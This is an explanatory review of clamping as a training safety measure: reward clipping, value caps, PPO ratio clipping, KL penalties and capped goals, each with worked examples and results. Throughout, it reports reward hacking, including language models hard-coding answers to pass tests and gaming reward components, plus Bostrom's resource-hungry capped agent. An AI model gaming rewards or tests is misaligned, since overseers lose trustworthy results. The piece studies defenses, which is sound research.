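# Clamping internal quantities as a safety measure: what bounds on rewards, values, divergence, entropy and activations guarantee

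## What it means to clamp an internal quantity

In machine learning, clamping means keeping a number inside a training process or a network within fixed limits, which can be an upper limit (a cap), a lower limit (a floor), or both. Engineers mostly clamp numbers to keep training stable. Safety researchers do it in the hope that a system whose internal numbers stay moderate will also behave moderately. The main cases are clipping the reward, capping value estimates, penalizing divergence from a trusted model, keeping entropy above a floor, and clamping activations.

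A behavioural guarantee is a proved statement about what a system will do, or how often. Deriving one from a limit on an internal quantity takes an argument, and nobody has supplied that argument for many of the limits in common use.

### Policies, rewards and reward hacking

Most of these limits come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving scores, called rewards. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that observes the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy starts close to random, and training shifts probability toward the actions that led to more reward.

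Rewards arrive one step at a time, but training aims at their total, the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With discounting, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The total matters because a good action may reduce the immediate reward. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone with a low battery that earns the most immediate reward by hovering over a crowd of users. It will soon fail if it stays, so it earns more overall by leaving to recharge, even though it loses reward for a while.

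Nobody can observe the return in advance, so many methods train a network to predict it, and this prediction is called a value estimate. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same situation. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

The thermostat's reward is close to what its owner wants. For most interesting tasks, no one can write such a reward, so designers use a proxy reward, a score that only approximates the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as maximizing the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. The examples in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) include a racing-game agent that spins in circles to collect points and never finishes the race, and language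 models that hard-code answers so that their programs pass the tests.

### Language models, reference models and activations

A language model is a policy too. The situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 entries. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

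Lambert describes several differences from the thermostat. Training starts from a capable model. One reward usually covers the whole response, without discounting. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers.

Since the starting model is already good, developers try not to wander far from it. They keep a frozen copy, the reference model, and train the policy to maximize

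expected reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ reference model)

where KL is a measure of distance and the developers choose β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. When optimization goes too far, Lambert reports, models produce repeated text, switch languages, or write mathematics that is easy to follow and badly wrong.

Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for it, called the activation. Later layers use this vector to compute their own, and the last layer produces the next-token probabilities. Researchers often look at a single direction in the space of these vectors. The projection of an activation is how far it extends along that direction. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a projection of 3 along the first axis and 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation clamp limits numbers such as these projections.

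### KL divergence and entropy

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained policy π and a reference π_ref it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

with the sum running over all possible outputs y. The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. Take two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, about 0.37 nats. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The order matters: swapping the two distributions gives 0.51.

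For a language model, the sum has too many terms to compute, so training code samples a response from the policy and takes the difference between its two log-probabilities. The average over many samples approaches the true value, but a single sample can be far off. In the two-answer example, one sample gives either +0.59 or −1.61, while the true value is 0.37.

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are:

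H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y)

An even split between two answers has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. A 0.9 to 0.1 split has an entropy of 0.33, and certainty has zero. Entropy does not depend on which answer is more likely, so swapping 0.9 and 0.1 does not change it.

### Four ways to bound a number

Two common methods, a clamp inside the computation and a constraint on the optimizer, keep a quantity within limits, though often a narrower quantity than one might think. Penalties and ratio clipping do not keep the quantity within limits.

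The simplest kind of clamp is inside the computation. If the number exceeds 10, for example, the code replaces it with 10. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found several such clamps in standard reinforcement learning code, which usually confines rewards to a range such as −5 to 5 and observations to −10 to 10. This kind of clamp holds for every input at the point where it is applied, but it doesn't limit the numbers computed before it. The method in *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) has this limitation. During training, it replaces the model's distribution for each token with the nearest one whose KL divergence from the previous policy is within a set limit. The network's own output, before the replacement, can still deviate arbitrarily, so the method adds a penalty to pull it back. The finished model runs without the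 replacement step.

A constraint on the optimizer changes the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, so that it shortens any update that would break the limit. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) limit the KL divergence of the old policy relative to the new one at each update. Their theory requires a limit in every possible situation, which is too many constraints to handle, so the practical method, TRPO, limits the average over the sampled situations. Engstrom and colleagues measured TRPO's average divergence and found that it stayed within the limit almost by construction, while the probabilities of individual actions changed by more than a ratio limit would have allowed. The limit also applies to each update separately, so a thousand permitted updates can move a policy very far from where it started.

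A penalty adds a cost to the training objective when the quantity grows. The trouble is that the coefficient sets an exchange rate, and the level the quantity ends up at is whatever falls out. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, have a neat example. Choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible, subject to sin x staying at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. Now drop the limit and minimize cos x + c sin x:

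- For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit.
- For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is as large as it can be.
- At c = 1 the two extremes tie.

No penalty coefficient gives 0.5. A penalty can give the same answer as a constraint when the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and someone knows the right coefficient, but both conditions are rare in deep learning. Ramirez and colleagues cite a case in which training a network to have 50% of its parameters at zero took seven runs with different coefficients.

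Adjusting the coefficient during training helps. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) doubled β when the measured divergence exceeded 1.5 times its target and halved it when the divergence fell below the target divided by 1.5. Updates still missed the target by a wide margin on rare occasions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out the one case in which a KL penalty does forbid an output. If the reference gives an output probability zero, any policy that produces it has infinite divergence. This rarely helps with language models, which normally give every token at least a tiny probability.

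Ratio clipping looks like a clamp in the code and works quite differently. It is the central device of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that the 2017 paper introduced. Let r be the probability of a sampled action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

with ε at, say, 0.2. If the action did better than average, raising its probability improves the objective until r reaches 1.2. Beyond that the objective is flat, and the sample contributes no gradient. In the words of Schulman and colleagues, this "removes the incentive" to go further. But nothing pulls r back, as *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) objects, and the other samples in the batch go on changing the same parameters.

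So r drifts out of the clipping range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all its tasks, against a nominal ceiling of 1.2. It also proves that when the gradient of the whole batch points the wrong way, an update pushes a ratio that is already out of range further out. Over a million samples, that condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. With a range of 0.9 to 1.1, *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports ratios from about 0.007 to 4.48, which grew without bound as the number of passes over each batch increased. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) has since shown that ratio clipping acts as a penalty, because the clipped objective has exactly the gradient of a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample.

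Clipping the ratio is still useful. On seven simulated robot tasks in the original paper, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping averaged 0.82 and training without any limit averaged −0.39. Engstrom and colleagues also found that in well-tuned runs the average KL divergence stayed low even when the largest ratios went outside the clipping range. Gradient clipping is a separate operation, and it is a true clamp because it shortens the gradient vector whenever the vector exceeds a set length.

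### A bounded ratio and an unbounded change

Wang and colleagues proved that, with three or more actions, the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one can be infinite even when the ratio for the sampled action stays within its limits. For example, suppose an office assistant has three options, and one training update changes their probabilities as follows.

| Action | Before | After | Ratio |
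|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Ask a person | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the files | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 |

The action in the training sample was "carry on". Its ratio is 1, in the middle of the permitted range from 0.8 to 1.2. The assistant now deletes the files half the time and never asks anyone.

More samples would help somewhat, but an action with a probability of 0.01 is still absent from a batch of 50 about 60% of the time. A language model also seldom receives exactly the same context twice, so there is often only one sample for each context. A limit on the ratio of every action, whether sampled or not, would have kept the probability of deletion from rising above 0.012.

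### Three questions about any bound

What a bound is worth as a safety measure depends on three things:

1. Does it apply to the true quantity, or to an estimate of it?
2. Does a theorem lead from the bound to behaviour?
3. Can the system reach the same behaviour without touching the bounded quantity?

Estimates can be too high or too low. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats PPO's probability ratio as a one-sample estimate of how much probability an update moves. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it, although only about 0.01 of probability has moved. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of about 0.81 and can pass unclipped, although 0.19 has moved. Optimization makes such errors worse than ordinary noise, because training selects for changes that the estimate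 misses.

TRPO's theorem says that the new policy's expected return is at least a computable approximation minus C times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, where C = 4aγ/(1 − γ)² and a is the largest advantage in absolute value. With γ at 0.99 and a at 1, C is about 39,600. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of that size would make the steps very small, so in practice they use a looser limit, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also bounds only the return computed from the training reward. If that reward is a proxy, the bound applies to the proxy, so the racing agent that spins in circles for points is consistent with it.

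Rerouting means reaching the same behaviour through quantities that the clamp does not cover. For example, a network might give a harmful answer whenever the sum of two projections reaches 1. If the first projection is clamped at 0, the second can still reach 1 by itself. Further training will tend to push the second projection to 1 if harmful answers earn reward.

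## Clipping and capping the reward

Reward clipping became common through programs that learn to play Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih and colleagues, 2013) describes one network design trained with the same settings on seven games whose scores differ greatly in size. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. This kept the error signals in a similar range, so one learning rate could be used for all the games. They warned that clipping might hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

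In 2015 the group published a larger version, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value estimate for each action. This time they clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that an agent trained this way can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even when the two come from very different situations.

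Training often fails without such a measure. The highest possible scores run from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), a standard agent playing a simple game called Catch scored 0.99 with ordinary rewards and 0.002 with every reward multiplied by 1,000.

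### Pop-Art and the unclipped score

Clipping also changes the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost can earn 1,600, but an agent with clipped rewards receives 1 for either, so it learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced Pop-Art to remove the clip without losing stability.

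Pop-Art normalizes the targets that the network learns to predict, each of which is a reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of these targets, and trains the network on each target minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Whenever the mean or standard deviation changes, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in game points stay the same. Rewards therefore keep their relative sizes, and a ghost is still worth far more than a pellet.

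Pop-Art's rescaled targets provably never exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size, whatever the rewards are, where β is the rate at which the running statistics update. For β = 0.0001 the limit is about 100. The limit applies only to these training targets, and the agent still pursues the full, unbounded score.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared typical gradient sizes across 57 Atari games. When they left out the most extreme 5% of games, these sizes varied by a factor of more than a million without either method, almost 10,000 with clipping, and about 20 with Pop-Art. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 games. Its scores, measured relative to human performance, were higher than clipping's by a median of 0.4% and a mean of 34%.

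Those averages combine large gains on some games with large losses on others. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored higher as a result. In Time Pilot it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything else that moved, which was safer and scored more over a whole game. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so neither gave much weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds away.

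*Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that counting rewards regardless of size suits many Atari games. This helps explain why clipping did so little damage there. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents that each played all 57 games. With Pop-Art, the median score was 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% without clipping. A baseline without Pop-Art barely reached 60% with clipping and was close to 0% without it.

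### What a bounded return proves

If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the discounted return has a magnitude of at most 1/(1 − γ), the return from a reward of 1 at every step. For DQN's discount factor of 0.99, this is 100. The bound holds for every policy, including the worst, so it cannot rule any out. Dividing all rewards by the largest possible reward magnitude would give the same bound without changing how policies are ranked. Clipping affects behaviour only because it gives different rewards the same value.

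Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.9 and −1,000 with probability 0.1. Action B always gives a reward of 0.5.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −99.1 | 0.5 |
| Average after clipping to ±1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.5 |

The clipped agent chooses A and would keep choosing it until the probability of disaster reached 25%, while an agent trained on the true rewards would switch to B at about 0.05%. The bound on the return holds in both cases.

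The floor causes all the harm in this example, since a cap at 1 with no floor would leave the −1,000 in place and the agent would choose B. Caps have the opposite effect on risk. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, for an expected reward of 10. A cap at 1 reduces the expected reward to 0.01, so the agent prefers a certain reward of 0.5. This is a loss if the 1,000 is a real benefit, but if it is a rare, enormous error in a proxy reward, the cap keeps the agent from pursuing it.

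### Goals with a ceiling

A limit on each reward still lets an agent collect rewards indefinitely. A stronger proposal is to cap the total reward, so that the agent can gain nothing more once it reaches the cap.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* raises a well-known objection to capping, summarized in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12*. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more from making surer of the count than from stopping. If success is worth 10, failure is worth 0, and the agent is 99% sure it has succeeded, its expected utility is 9.9. A recount that makes it 99.9% sure raises this to 9.99, and another might raise it to 9.999. Since the expected utility never reaches 10, the agent could keep taking resources to build better counting equipment. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion.

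The guide also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that intelligence does not bring with it a desire to dominate others. That is a fair reply to some stories about AI, but Bostrom's argument requires only an agent that values extra certainty and gives up nothing to get it.

The weaker assumption is that the agent's objective includes a penalty for each recount. If the penalty is 0.01, the first recount above is worth doing because it gains 0.09, but the second gains only 0.009, so the agent stops. The guide's suggestions, such as short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil, work similarly because they make it less valuable to spend a long time becoming more certain. But a penalty only discourages the use of resources that the objective counts. If the objective deducts for the agent's electricity but not for other people's land, the agent has no reason to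 leave the land alone.

Another design is the satisficer, an agent that aims only for a set level of expected utility. If its target is nine expected paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer is about as dangerous as a maximizer. A maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same goal, so a satisficer that can modify itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximizer, and the target does not forbid this.

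Commenters on Armstrong's post pointed out gaps in the argument. A satisficer that has already reached its target has no reason to change. A satisficer below its target is indifferent between all the plans that would reach the target, so its behaviour depends on a tie-breaking rule that the definition leaves out. It might also prefer modest requests, because trying to take over would provoke resistance.

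One commenter found a case where a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximizer to meet its target. It enters a game show with a target of nine paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, it can take nine or turn them down and get ten. A satisficer would take the nine, for an expected total of 8.5, while a maximizer would get ten, for an expected total of exactly 9. Another commenter replied that an agent could avoid the rewrite by choosing a whole strategy in advance, though here it would choose the same strategy as a maximizer.

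The discussion also distinguished two kinds of cap, min(E[U], 9) and E[min(U, 9)], where E is the expected value and U is the number of paperclips. A gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, so it gets the maximum score of 9 under the first cap. Under the second cap it is almost worthless, because even a win counts as only 9. The second cap is much safer with gambles, but it is also the one that leads to endless recounting, and neither cap limits the means an agent may use.

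### An experiment with a capped total

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a reward with a capped total on small simulated agents. In the main task, an agent in a grid world has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it receives a "satiation" reward based on three needs: seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5. The drive is the sum of their squares, which starts at 0.75, and the satiation reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. Over an episode these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no policy can collect more than 0.75 in satiation reward. Discounting does not raise this limit.

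Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero. PPO agents with this action learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

This is strange because solving the task yields more reward. On each of 200 sampled layouts of the first task, an agent that pressed the reset once or twice and then finished could earn at least 1.46, about twice what any agent can earn without finishing. The trained agents earned about 0.7, and their choices stayed close to random. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task, and is wary of saying that the agents learned to tamper with their reward. Bostrom describes a different problem, in which an agent pursues its capped goal too well.

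The satiation reward helped as long as the agent couldn't reset it. In the setting where Metoyer tested this, agents with only the reward for finishing solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, and adding the satiation reward raised this to 20 of 20. Making the reset available lowered it to 1 of 20. A penalty of 0.01 per press raised it to 3 of 20, and a penalty of 0.1 restored it to 20 of 20, though Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too small. The cap was 0.75 throughout, so the recovery came from the penalty.

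### Ceilings on a reward model's score

The case for capping rewards in language-model training is that a reward model's highest scores are its least reliable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of limiting these scores. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, to imitate good answers. They then trained a reward model, which picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs, and ran PPO against it on about 33,000 examples. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the trained model gave better answers than the starting model.

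With no limit on the reward, the reward model's score kept rising while the win rate against the starting model fell. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one model produced a stream of technical and aerospace terms with almost no meaning. Fu and colleagues tried fixed ceilings on the score r. With min(r, 5) in place of r, for example, the policy gained nothing from scores above 5. Lower ceilings reduced the reward model's score and improved the win rate, as did raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

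Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the hard ceiling with a smooth curve:

training reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

r_ref is the reward model's score for the starting model's answer to the same prompt, or the average score over several such answers. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5. A lead of 2 points gets 0.88, 5 points gets 0.993, and 10 points gets 0.99995, so most of the gain comes from the first few points and extreme scores add almost nothing.

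The curve can also be read as the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. Fu and colleagues found that this estimate tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, where the new answer's reward is only 1.4 points above the reference's, and became unreliable beyond that.

They tested each method after one pass through the training data. In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the reward model's scores. The AlpacaEval column gives the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model, so the starting model itself scores 50%. It scored 4.6 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

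| Method | Reward used in training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | r | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Meanstd | (r − μ)/s | 0.0% | 1.5 |
| Clip | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| LSC | logarithm of a PAR-like curve, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Minmax | r rescaled so that the lowest score so far is 0 and the highest is 1 | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| PAR | formula above | 70.8% | 5.1 |

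Methods that changed the reward model had mixed results. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave 60.7%, and two other changes to reward model training gave 0.0%.

A likely reason clipping did no better than leaving the reward alone is that the limits moved with the policy's scores, though Fu and colleagues did not test this. Suppose scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the ceiling is 1. Once the policy has learned to score around 6, the ceiling is 7. At every stage, the policy can gain by scoring a little above its current average, and the ceiling rises as its scores do. By contrast, the ceiling in min(r, 5) is fixed, and so is PAR's reference score, which comes from a model that does not change during training.

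Minmax complicates this explanation because its limits also move. But they can only move apart, and the reward always lies between 0 and 1, so each extra point of raw score tends to count for less as training continues. In a second pass through the data, Minmax's win rate declined while PAR's held up. LSC's reward has a fixed ceiling of zero, but LSC still fell slightly below the starting model on AlpacaEval. A fixed ceiling therefore seems to help, but it isn't enough on its own.

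### What the fixed range guarantees

Fu and colleagues prove one theorem about bounded rewards. If the reward at every token is between −1 and 1, the return lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The variance of any quantity is at most a quarter of the squared width of its range, so the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their γ of 0.999, this bound is one million. They use the theorem, which does not concern the quality of the answers, to explain why value estimates were more stable under PAR.

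A bounded reward limits how far the policy can diverge from the starting model when training also includes a KL penalty. Under PAR, the starting model has an average reward of 0.5 and a divergence of zero, and no policy can have a reward above 1. Ignoring discounting, the policy that maximizes the reward minus β × KL must score at least 0.5 on that objective, so its penalty is at most 0.5. With the coefficient of 0.005 in these experiments, the divergence is at most 0.5/0.005 = 100 nats. Clipping around a running mean gives no such limit, because the reward has no fixed maximum. The 100-nat limit is very loose, since it would let a policy become certain of an answer that had a probability of e^−100 under the starting model.

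PAR's benefit also depends on the model. In a second set of PPO experiments, on a dataset of helpful dialogues, Fu and colleagues compared PAR with unshaped rewards on four base models. Three of them showed reward hacking without shaping. Gemma2-9B's win rate eventually fell to zero with unshaped rewards but remained stable with PAR. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, improved steadily with or without PAR. Two of the researchers rated 200 answers by hand and agreed with the automated judge about 75% of the time. Fu and colleagues report that PAR adds little to the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main use is to give developers more time to stop training before the model gets worse.

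### Group standardization in GRPO

A cap can disappear altogether in the next step of the calculation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a training method that does without a learned value estimate. For each prompt it samples a group of answers and compares each reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

(The code also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) Suppose four answers score 4, 4, 4 and 12, the last is a hack, and a developer caps the reward at 5.

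| | Rewards | Mean | Deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cap | 4, 4, 4, 12 | 6 | 3.46 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| With the cap | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

The advantages are identical, so training pushes just as hard toward the hack. Any cap above 4 would give the same result. PAR's flat region has the same weakness, since rewards of 0.990, 0.990, 0.990 and 0.995 produce the same advantages.

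The cap matters when the scores in a group vary more. For scores of 4, 4, 8 and 12, the last two answers have advantages of 0.30 and 1.51. A cap at 5 gives both an advantage of 1, which weakens the push toward the answer that scored 12 and strengthens the push toward the one that scored 8. If every answer in the group scores above the cap, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the policy, but a single answer below the cap restores the full-sized advantages.

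Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes one, Dr. GRPO, in which the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. In the example, the hack's advantage would be 6 without the cap and 0.75 with it, so the cap would weaken the update toward the hack by a factor of eight. Whether a reward cap has any effect can therefore depend on how the training code computes advantages.

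PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO in Fu and colleagues' experiments. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate without shaping fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as the reward model's score rose. With PAR it also fell, but ended near 0.62. On Gemma2-9B, both versions showed mild reward hacking late in training. On Qwen3-4B, both improved throughout, and the unshaped version finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 to 0.81. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO's lack of a value estimate, because they believe PAR works largely by stabilizing that estimate. GRPO's standardization of rewards is another possible cause, and these experiments do not separate the two.

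### Hacking a reward that is already bounded

Clipping can make two rewards equal but never reverses their order. The top-scoring answer in a group therefore still scores at or above the group average, so its advantage can shrink to zero but can't become negative. If that answer is a hack, clipping can reduce how strongly training reinforces it but can't make training penalize it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a small example in which a policy chooses among eight possible answers. The proxy reward assigns the highest advantages to two answers whose true advantages are negative, so training raises their probability when it should lower it. Clipping the proxy reward cannot correct this error because the advantages have the wrong sign.

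One remedy is to change what earns the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a model earned separate points for correct answers and for certain behaviours. The model learned to collect the behaviour points without getting more answers right, and by step 1,302 its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The author argues that changing the weights of the reward components would only move the problem to another component, and proposes awarding the behaviour points only when the answer is correct.

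Rewards from automatic checkers have an upper limit, because a response can do no better than pass every check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow instructions that a program can verify. The rate at which the model satisfied them rose from 22% to 41%, but the quality of its responses fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and their length from 485 to 152.

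The paper's method, CALIF, adds a bonus for responses whose likelihood under a reference model lies within a set range. With it, the model satisfied 29% of the instructions and quality stayed at 4.01, so the protection eliminated more than half of the gain. Both limits were necessary. Quality fell to 2.16 again without the lower limit, and to 3.51 without the upper limit because increasingly predictable responses could still earn the bonus. With a plain likelihood bonus and no range, quality fell to 1.91 and responses grew to more than three times their original length.

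## Capping value estimates

With clipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, DQN's return cannot exceed 100, but networks that predict returns are not bounded this way and often output impossible values. Many training methods try to limit these predictions because the policy learns from them.

### Why estimates run too high

After each action, Q-learning, the method behind DQN, moves its value estimate for that action toward a target:

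target = reward + γ × (highest estimate among the next actions)

Taking the highest of several value estimates favors those that are too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5, even though the errors average zero. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages 0.998. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this result to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz.

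The target passes the excess back to the previous situation, which adds its own. If every situation has two equally good actions with fresh errors of this size, the total excess settles at 0.99 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 49.5, about half of the highest possible return.

Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic). They often take no explicit maximum over actions, but they still overestimate values because training shifts the policy toward actions that the critic rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved this for small policy updates, provided that the critic's estimates do not start out too low. On two simulated walking robots, they also compared a critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the policy's actual returns, and the estimates were clearly too high.

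### Soft divergence

Estimates can also grow without limit when nothing selects for errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) illustrates this with a known example in which one situation leads to another. The network has a single parameter w, and predicts w for the first situation and 2w for the second. Every reward is zero, so the correct w is 0. If w starts above zero, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the target for the first situation is 0.99 × 2w. This is higher than w, so training raises w, which also raises the target. w keeps growing unless training also updates the second situation often enough to lower it.

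To find out how often value estimates diverge, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. They kept DQN's clipped rewards and discount factor, so any estimate with an absolute value above 100 had to be wrong. They called it soft divergence when estimates passed this bound.

It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which computes its targets with the same network it is training. The rate was 94% when the target contained one real reward before the estimate, and 21% when it contained ten. Double Q-learning, in which one network picks the next action and an older copy evaluates it, reduced the rate to about 10%.

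Estimates often climbed above a million and then usually fell back below 100, and none grew without limit. Runs with soft divergence tended to perform worse, but some with estimates around 1,000 performed reasonably well. Van Hasselt and colleagues take this to mean that the inflated estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

### A hard cap at the known maximum

The simplest remedy is to replace any estimate above 100 with 100 when computing the target. Since no reward exceeds 1, the target cannot exceed 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, and the runaway growth stops. In the example with two situations, w climbs to 99 and stays there. The true value is still 0, so the cap stops the error from growing but doesn't remove it.

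A cap also does little for the choice between actions. Suppose an agent has three options:

| Action | Estimate | Estimate capped at 100 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 100 | 20 |
| B | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Without the cap, the agent chooses A, the worst action. The cap makes A and B tie, with C still behind both. Choosing between A and B at random earns 50 on average, which is better than 20 but well short of 90. A cap of 90 or lower would make all three tie. No cap can put C first, because capping never reverses the order of two estimates. If the estimate for A had been 95, a cap at 100 would not have changed it.

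Where the code applies the cap also matters. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that clips the value estimates used in targets to the range that the rewards allow, but does not clip the critic that the policy learns from. If it did, the gradient would be zero whenever the critic's unclipped output left that range, so training could no longer push the output back.

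Caps have been most useful in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action. In *B3C*, Kim and Sycara (2025) trained teams of simulated agents this way. They capped the value estimates used in targets at the highest return in the data, and combined this cap with a term that rewards copying the recorded actions. On expert data for a running robot with six controllers, adding the cap raised the return from 1,043 to 5,404.

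The best return in that data was 3,866, so capping the estimates did not limit the return the policy could achieve. The cap worked by keeping the critic stable, which let Kim and Sycara give more weight to reward and less to copying. It did not help in every case. On a mixed dataset for a hopping robot, for example, the return fell from 3,502 to 3,328. Kim and Sycara offer no theoretical analysis of the method.

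### A range built into the network

Another approach is to design the network so that it cannot predict a value outside a fixed range. The network assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced values between a minimum and a maximum, and the estimate is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. C51, a method from 2017, trains these probabilities to match the distribution of possible returns.

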